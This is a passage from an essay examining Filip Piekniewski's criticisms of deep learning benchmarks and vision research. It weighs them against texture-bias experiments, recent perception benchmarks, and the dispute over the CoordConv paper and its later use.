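Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 in different ways. They compared each version's accuracy on ImageNet with how well a system that locates objects, built on that version, scored on the PASCAL VOC benchmark.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Object-location score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1 | 70.7 |
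| Repainted pictures only | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7 | 75.1 |

The first two networks are 16 points apart on ImageNet but equally good for locating objects. The first and third have almost the same ImageNet score but are more than four points apart at locating objects. This is a clear case of a benchmark score being a poor guide to performance on a related task, although it took a second benchmark to reveal the problem.

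The same experiment counts against Piekniewski's diagnosis, because training on repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's preference for shape from 22% to 81% without any change to its architecture. He had taken the cat results as a warning that the whole approach to vision was "likely fundamentally flawed" and offered his PVM as a new direction, while admitting that he could not yet show it recognising sketches. He did suspect, however, that a focused training set would help a great deal with sketches.

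*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares vision models with published findings on how people group the elements of a picture. It reports that models with similar benchmark scores differ significantly in behaviour. How closely a model resembles people depends on the task. This resemblance matters to anyone who uses a model to predict how readers will see a chart, but much less to someone who only wants the right label.

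### Mirrors, shadows and lamps

In February 2018 Piekniewski responded to a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, that there was no need to argue about intelligence because one could simply test for it. So as not to be accused of empty criticism, Piekniewski proposed three tests:

- Say whether a photograph contains a mirror, and later, where it is.
- Match each shadow to the object that casts it.
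- Work out from the shadows how many lamps light a scene, starting with one to five.

He wrote that people find all three fairly trivial and that no existing system came close. A computer can score answers to all three, so he objected to the choice of measures, not to measurement itself. He also listed work he considered a waste of computing, including gaining another 0.1% on ImageNet and producing more demonstrations of style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Nine months later, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to produce the best evidence for his point about texture.

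The blur story shows why his tests would need careful design. Many mirrors hang over bathroom sinks, so a network could do well on the yes-or-no version by recognising bathrooms, unless the test included plenty of bathrooms without mirrors. Asking for the mirror's position makes that shortcut less useful.

Some 2026 benchmarks also use visual tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 kinds of task, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, with five examples of each. In July 2026, three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 examples, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. In November, *HumanSightBench* (2026) reported on 2,876 questions about basic perception. Before the newer GPT-6 Astra was added, eight models had all failed 461 of the questions in each of three attempts. The same was true of 61.8%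 of the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra then took first place outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but trailed a rival on others, such as colour perception.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks of visual intuition and attributed 53% of them to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the picture does not show directly. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

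Testing a model only once on each question can also hide how it fails. Suppose one model is right 97% of the time on every question, with independent errors, and another always fails the same 3% of questions. Both score about 97% on a single run. If a question counted as correct only when the model answered it correctly five times in a row, the first would drop to about 86% and the second would stay at 97%. The first model's failures are much harder to predict.

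On other visual tasks, the models now score higher than people. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments about where the objects in a scene would be after a movement. On questions of relative position, such as which object is closer, people scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2%. On questions about whether things are within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the gaps are approximate.

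Piekniewski claims that "superhuman" perception, in many if not all cases, means only that the machine fits the formal measure while people understand the task differently. In *FlowBench*, a manual check confirmed the official answer to every question that both human participants missed, so bad labels do not explain those errors. His claim could still explain one result. When a movement changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and every error was the answer that had been correct before the movement. They may have failed to imagine the change, or they may have answered a simpler question than the one asked.

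### Catapults and the Moon

Piekniewski argues that measurable progress may be no progress at all. In the slot-machine post, he mocks companies for advertising how many miles their cars had driven without human intervention. By that standard, he writes, the catapult was measurable progress towards the Moon in about 399 BC, and the cannon was another big step in the twelfth century. Cannons went on shooting higher and further for centuries without taking anyone to the Moon.

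The cannon analogy shows that scores can keep rising even when a method has a ceiling. A cannon has to give its shot all its speed inside the barrel, while a rocket keeps accelerating, and a table of height records would never have revealed that difference. But the example works because we already know that rockets went higher than cannons. It doesn't show whether deep learning has a similar ceiling.

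Piekniewski was inconsistent about how far his criticism went. In *Outside the box* (2017), he writes that progress has obviously been made and that deep learning is "another small step on a long path". In *AI winter addendum* (2018), he writes that the field is "not even moving in the right direction". His evidence for the harsher view includes an early study of new CIFAR-10 test images. But Recht and colleagues found that models that scored higher on the original test images also scored higher on such new ones, which is hard to reconcile with movement in the wrong direction.

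His historical example is weak too. He says in *Outside the box* that researchers thought they had solved the reading of written characters in the 1990s, until CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out programs, proved them wrong. But CAPTCHAs were a harder task, designed to defeat the programs of the day. The older task stayed solved, since a convolutional network from the 1990s still reads about 99% of the newly recovered MNIST digits.

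*Mt. intelligence* (Piekniewski, 2017) offers a better analogy than the cannon. It represents tasks as places on a map and performance as height. Human intelligence is a broad, flat-topped mountain, and AI systems are thin, shaky towers that sometimes rise above it. On this view, AI progress is real but narrow. The analogy suited the systems of 2017, which mostly did one thing each. It suits a general model like GPT-6 Astra less well, although the model's performance is still far from even, as its results on perception show.

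Mathematical results would test the cannon analogy better than scores do, because they involve no test set. One example is the problem of finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. According to *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs*, a 2002 paper, one known algorithm ran in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of links m, but relied on random choices. Bernard Chazelle had one without random choices that took time proportional to m × α, where α grows extraordinarily slowly with the size of the network. It was an open question whether an algorithm that only compares the weights of links could run in linear time without random choices.

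An AI system that found such an algorithm and proved it correct would have made progress. Yet a benchmark of running times might show no gain, because α is at most about 4 for any network that could exist in practice. This would be the reverse of the cannon story. The objections to benchmark scores would not apply to the proof. It would cover every network, so there would be no sample to overfit. A thousand earlier failed attempts would not make the proof less correct, whereas the best of a thousand noisy scores is too high.

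Another defence of benchmarks is their history. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and calls the deep learning revolution of the 2010s a triumph for benchmarking.

Piekniewski could reply that mathematics was never his goal. In *AI winter* (2018), an October update to his prediction of a collapse, he says he "could not care less" about results in games. For him "the only problem really worth solving in AI" is Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make machines do what people find intellectually hard than to make them see and move about as a small child does. By that standard, a score of 10.6% on easy visual tasks is relevant, and a new algorithm for spanning trees would not be. This position is coherent, but it is a much narrower claim than the claim that measurable progress may not mean anything.

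His later posts soften the claim in places but don't abandon it. At the end of 2020 he granted that DeepMind's AlphaFold had made some progress on predicting protein shapes, a problem he considered important. In *Ai Reflections*, he argues that models which rely on correlation can be right very often but for the wrong reasons, and he calls this the fatal weakness of current AI. Good scores alone cannot refute this version of the claim. It is a weaker objection to a proof, which is correct however the model found it.

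*Singularity missed* (November 2024) discusses a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that matches the growth of computing power to the brains of various animals. Piekniewski measures AI against an insect's brain first, and concludes that AI is at least 23 years behind the chart's predictions.

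## The CoordConv dissection and how readers responded

Piekniewski's best-known post, *Autopsy of a deep learning paper* (July 2018), criticizes a single paper in detail. He begins by sorting the papers he has read, probably several thousand, into types. He calls a paper scientific if it conveys an idea that explains something or reports an experiment that reveals something fundamental. An engineering paper solves a particular practical problem, and it can be narrow or dull as long as the solution works and has some advantage, such as lower cost.

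He thinks most machine learning papers do neither. Their authors work like engineers, but their goal is a better score on an academic dataset, and they usually pursue it with an ad hoc trick and too little statistical testing. He calls this "academic engineering". He adds that some authors have a trivial idea, which may still be useful, and pile academic engineering on top of it to make the paper look impressive.

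He accuses Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), seven researchers at Uber, of doing this in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*. The paper introduces CoordConv, a convolutional layer that also receives each pixel's coordinates as input.

### Painting one pixel

In *A Retrospective for "An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks"*, Liu, Lehman and Yosinski recall that the work began as an attempt to make GANs draw simple objects at random positions. They spent months on it, simplifying the task after each failure, and ended with one that looks too easy to fail, in which a network receives the coordinates of a pixel on a 64 by 64 canvas and must light only that pixel.

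In one test, the team trained networks on a random 80% of the 3,136 positions, so nearly every test pixel had training pixels around it. The best ordinary convolutional network, which had about 200,000 weights and trained for more than an hour, lit 86% of the test pixels correctly. In a harder test, they trained on three quarters of the canvas and tested on the remaining quarter, where the networks got almost nothing right.

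A convolutional filter applies the same operation at every position, so its output doesn't directly depend on where it is. The painting networks started from a single point and doubled the picture's width six times. At each doubling the network had to pick the correct half, which amounts to computing one binary digit of the coordinate. Positions 31 and 32 are neighbours but differ in all six digits (011111 and 100000), which probably explains why training on neighbouring pixels helped so little.

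CoordConv adds two channels to the layer's input, one holding every pixel's row number and the other its column number. The network copies the target coordinates to every position, so the layer can compare them with each pixel's own coordinates. Where position doesn't matter, training can set the weights on these channels to zero, which leaves an ordinary convolution. Liu and colleagues found that CoordConv networks with about 7,500 weights lit every test pixel correctly in both tests after 10 to 20 seconds of training.

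Ordinary networks also had trouble reading the coordinates of a lit pixel. An ordinary network with 85,000 weights was off by less than half a pixel on average in the random test but failed completely on the missing quarter. A smaller ordinary network came within about five pixels on the missing quarter but did badly in the random test. A CoordConv network with 900 weights did well on both.

The team then tried CoordConv on other tasks.

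| Task | Measure | Ordinary network | With CoordConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting a square, random test | IoU | 0.83 at best | 1.00 |
| Finding scattered MNIST digits | Average IoU of proposed boxes | 0.151 | 0.187 |
| Atari: Asterix | Average score | 16,250 | 35,300 |
| Atari: Ms. Pac-Man | Average score | 2,557.5 | 3,945 |
| Atari: Asteroids | Average score | 2,082.5 | 1,912.5 |
| ImageNet | Right label among top five | 92.71% | 92.76% |

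These results are weaker than those for the single pixel. The abstract's "24% better IOU" for finding digits is a relative gain, from a low base, on small artificial images. For image generation, the team trained GANs to draw one red and one blue shape, and used entropy to measure how widely the positions varied. The real pictures scored 4.0 for each colour. CoordConv raised the red shape's score from 3.13 to 3.30 and the blue shape's from 2.69 to 2.93. But the positions of the two shapes relative to each other became less varied. Their score fell from 2.81 to 2.62, compared with 3.5 for the real pictures.

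The abstract also says that agents playing Atari games "benefit significantly". Of the nine games, only Asterix and Ms. Pac-Man had p-values below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for nine games lowers the threshold to 0.0056. Asterix, at 0.0003, is well below that, but Ms. Pac-Man, at 0.0065, is slightly above it. Piekniewski had been complaining about uncorrected tests for more than a year, yet his post doesn't mention the games. He may not have had the figures, since a reviewer of the version submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, complained that it had no table of them.

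### The hand-built solution

His main exhibit is about fifty lines of Python that read off a lit pixel's coordinates without any training. The code calculates the row as

row = H − Σ max(0, H × A(i, j) − i),

where H is the height of the image, i is the row number at each position, and A(i, j) is 1 at the lit pixel and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the image is 70 pixels high and the lit pixel is in row 20. At that pixel, 70 − 20 gives 50. At every other position the result is 0 − i, which is zero or negative, so the maximum turns it into 0. The sum over the whole image is therefore 50, and 70 − 50 returns 20. The same steps with the width give the column. A convolutional network can do every one of these operations.

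Piekniewski leaves the opposite direction, from coordinates to pixel, as an exercise for the reader. It has a short answer too. For a target in row r and column c, each pixel can calculate

max(0, 1 − |i − r| − |j − c|),

which is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. He is right that the task is trivial for a network that has the coordinates.

But his code starts by filling in the coordinate maps that CoordConv adds. It shows that the task is easy with those maps, as Liu and colleagues had said. Their surprising result was about what ordinary networks learn without the maps, and his code has no bearing on it.

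Readers made this objection on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One pointed out that people can always solve algorithmic toy tasks by hand. Adding two numbers that are far apart in a long sequence takes one line of code, but it is still a useful test of whether a recurrent network can learn to connect distant items. Piekniewski replied that the paper would have been much better if it had included code like his, because the team would have had more room to explore the GANs. This is sensible advice, but a much milder criticism than the one in his post.

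Piekniewski wrote that the shrinking layers of ordinary convolutional networks were almost designed to ignore where things are, so their failure was no surprise. This explains some of their trouble reading a position from a picture, but not their trouble drawing a picture from a position, because the layers grow in that task.

A solution that someone can write by hand may still be hard for a network to learn. Piekniewski's hand-built network works perfectly with a ReLU, the standard operation that replaces negative values with zero. In the retrospective, Lehman recalls that the coordinate-reading network suddenly began to work with CoordConv, and that he didn't know which change was responsible. The working version turned out to have no ReLUs. The network was sensitive to them in ways he found hard to explain, and the team had left this detail out of the paper.

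### Whether the idea was new

Piekniewski's claim that practitioners would take the fix for granted was better supported. On Hacker News he also criticised the paper for saying too little about earlier uses of coordinates. Another commenter pointed to "untied" biases, an option in the neural network library Lasagne since 2014, which let a layer learn a separate constant for each position. CoordConv is closely related to this method. With the simplest filters, it adds a × i + b × j to the output at row i and column j, which is a bias that changes linearly across the image. This takes two weights per output channel, whereas separate biases on a 64 by 64 canvas take 4,096.

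The revised paper cites earlier networks for image segmentation and robot control that used some form of position information. Liu and colleagues admit in the retrospective that they learned of many similar methods only after publishing. "People yelled at us, then we added a lot of cites," Yosinski says. The retrospective doesn't mention Piekniewski.

Yosinski defends the paper by saying that novelty was not its aim. He considers the discovery of the problem the most important part and calls the fix "almost irrelevant". But the team put the fix's name in the title, and Liu says in the same conversation that this was good for selling the paper. Piekniewski and the team were to some extent judging different things, and the title encouraged readers to judge the fix.

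The paper deserved more credit by the standard Piekniewski himself later set. In his October post *Deep learning*, Piekniewski (2018) compares most papers in the field to the efforts of hobbyists who build powerful PCs to hold a benchmark record for a few days. He makes an exception for a small fraction, mostly papers that "try to show the deficits of deep learning" and discuss the reasons. He adds that a scientific paper needn't beat a benchmark, or even answer a question if it asks a good one. Liu and colleagues had reported a deficit and asked how far it affected other tasks.

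### The hundred GPUs

Readers most often quoted the passage about ImageNet. Liu and colleagues had added a small CoordConv layer to ResNet-50 and trained it on 100 GPUs. Piekniewski mocked them for using so much hardware to find a difference in the fourth decimal place. He thought they could have just said that they expected no difference, or run the check on MNIST.

Several commenters called this unfair. The details were in an appendix, where the team explained that classification depends more on what is in a picture than on where it is, so they expected little change. In the company's announcement, Liu, Molino and Petroski Such (2018) had described the gain as "only a microscopic improvement". The number of GPUs is also a poor measure of the total computation, since 100 GPUs running for an hour do roughly the work of one running for 100 hours.

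The defence has a gap, however. Reviews published by NeurIPS (2018) show that the submitted version called the ImageNet gain significant, with a p-value of 0.051. One reviewer called this "simply a false claim". In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues list five runs of each network. The first three give a p-value of 0.051 and a lead of 0.09 percentage points for CoordConv, so the original claim evidently rested on those. With all five, the lead falls to 0.04 points and the p-value rises to 0.11, and the revised paper says the difference is not significant.

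Piekniewski's usual warning about chance applied here, but his joke about the hardware was misplaced. The team nearly mistook noise for a gain because they had done too few runs, and they corrected this by using more computation.

Some commenters worried that mocking a null result would discourage researchers from publishing such results, which would leave the literature with a misleading selection of successes. Piekniewski replied that he "totally" agreed that researchers should publish negative results, "but without the fanfares". He suspected that some reviewer expecting a positive result would have rejected a humbler version of the paper. But at least one of the actual reviewers asked the team to state more clearly that accuracy hadn't improved, and thought it useful to know that CoordConv did no harm.

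### Praise and tone

Piekniewski found the praise for the paper even funnier than the paper. He wrote that "acolytes", including some prominent researchers, had praised something obvious on Twitter and under Uber's announcement. One commenter agreed that the praise was the troubling part, and suspected that Uber's name had attracted more attention than the substance deserved. The post doesn't name or quote any of these admirers, so it is hard to tell whether they admired the fix or the discovery that ordinary networks fail. If they admired the discovery, the simplicity of the fix doesn't count against their praise.

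Other readers objected to his manner. One said the post was "like a hit piece" and felt sorry for the scientists. Piekniewski answered that the whole point of science is to attack ideas and papers. He said friends should be the first to attack a paper, followed by reviewers and then independent readers like himself, and that nobody should take it personally.

A commenter replied by quoting Piekniewski's lines back at him, including the suggestion that the team had jumped "straight to Tensorflow", a programming library, instead of sitting down to think. That remark is about people, as is his question about why Uber's researchers weren't building a self-driving car. Piekniewski admitted the sarcasm but didn't apologise for it. The tone also lost him some support on the substance. One reader who thought the paper "kind of silly" and the idea old still said that the post's main criticisms missed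 the point.

### What became of CoordConv

Liu and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at NeurIPS in December 2018. All three reviewers had questioned its originality and wanted more evidence from realistic tasks. After the team responded, two reviewers said that a systematic study was valuable even though the method wasn't entirely new. The third was still unsure about originality but withdrew their other objections.

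Later use of CoordConv is better evidence than three reviewers' opinions. Long, Deng and colleagues (2020), at Baidu, used it in *PP-YOLO*, a fast object detector. On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, CoordConv raised average precision from 43.5% to 44.0%. It added 30,000 weights to a network of 43.9 million and slowed the detector from 74.8 to 74.1 images per second. They added their improvements one after another and reported a single score for each step, so the gain might differ in another order or be partly due to chance.

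Researchers still use the layer. *Signal Intensity-weighted coordinate channels improve learning stability and generalisation* (2025) uses CoordConv as the baseline to improve on for finding cell nuclei in smear tests and sudden changes in heart recordings. *Parameter conditioned interpretable U-Net surrogate model for data-driven predictions of convection-diffusion-reaction processes* (2026) adds coordinate channels to a network that imitates physical simulations, because conditions at the edge of a region affect the solution inside it. *MITE-Net* (2026) uses them to detect tiny targets in 4K video. *Beyond Convolution* (2026), a classification of image-processing operators, lists CoordConv as a way to encode position.

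This answers Piekniewski's question "What is the point?" Engineers who know in principle that extra features sometimes help can still benefit from a tested account of a particular one, under a name they can look up. The idea is still simple, but Piekniewski had allowed that a trivial idea could be useful.

Not everything about position in convolutional networks was obvious in 2018, either. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) found that ordinary networks pick up some position information from zero-padding, the border of zeros that designers add to keep a layer's output the same size as its input. The zeros affect a filter's output near the edge, and later layers can carry that signal inwards. Position was much harder to recover from VGG-16 when the experimenters removed its padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*,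 confirmed the role of padding in a larger study and found that position information helps in some tasks and hurts in others. Ordinary networks therefore have some information about position, although the simplest explanation of the CoordConv results might suggest they have none.

### Lipton and Steinhardt's version

In the same month as the autopsy, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made several of the same complaints in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), written for a debate workshop at ICML. They describe four habits among researchers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what produced a gain (for instance, crediting a new architecture when the improvement came from tuning), using mathematics to impress readers instead of helping them, and choosing words that suggest more than the results support.

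Piekniewski's criticism that the CoordConv paper surrounded a trivial idea with "heavy artillery" resembles the complaint about mathematics, except that he was objecting to computing power rather than equations. The complaint about the source of gains also fits the paper, because the team had left out the sensitivity to ReLUs.

Unlike Piekniewski, Lipton and Steinhardt drew on many papers, including their own, and said they would probably fall into the same habits again. They took examples mainly from established researchers and institutions they admired, because junior students might suffer from the attention and couldn't reply on equal terms. Piekniewski made a similar allowance when he wrote that he would have minded the CoordConv paper less from students at a small university. But Lipton and Steinhardt stressed that a paper with one of these faults isn't necessarily bad, whereas he treated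 one paper as exposing "the shallowness of the current deep learning research".

Neither a single paper nor a set of examples chosen to illustrate a fault can show how common that fault is. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this limit and say they are not judging the overall quality of the field's science. They also credit the field with much better standards of reproducibility than it had ten years earlier.
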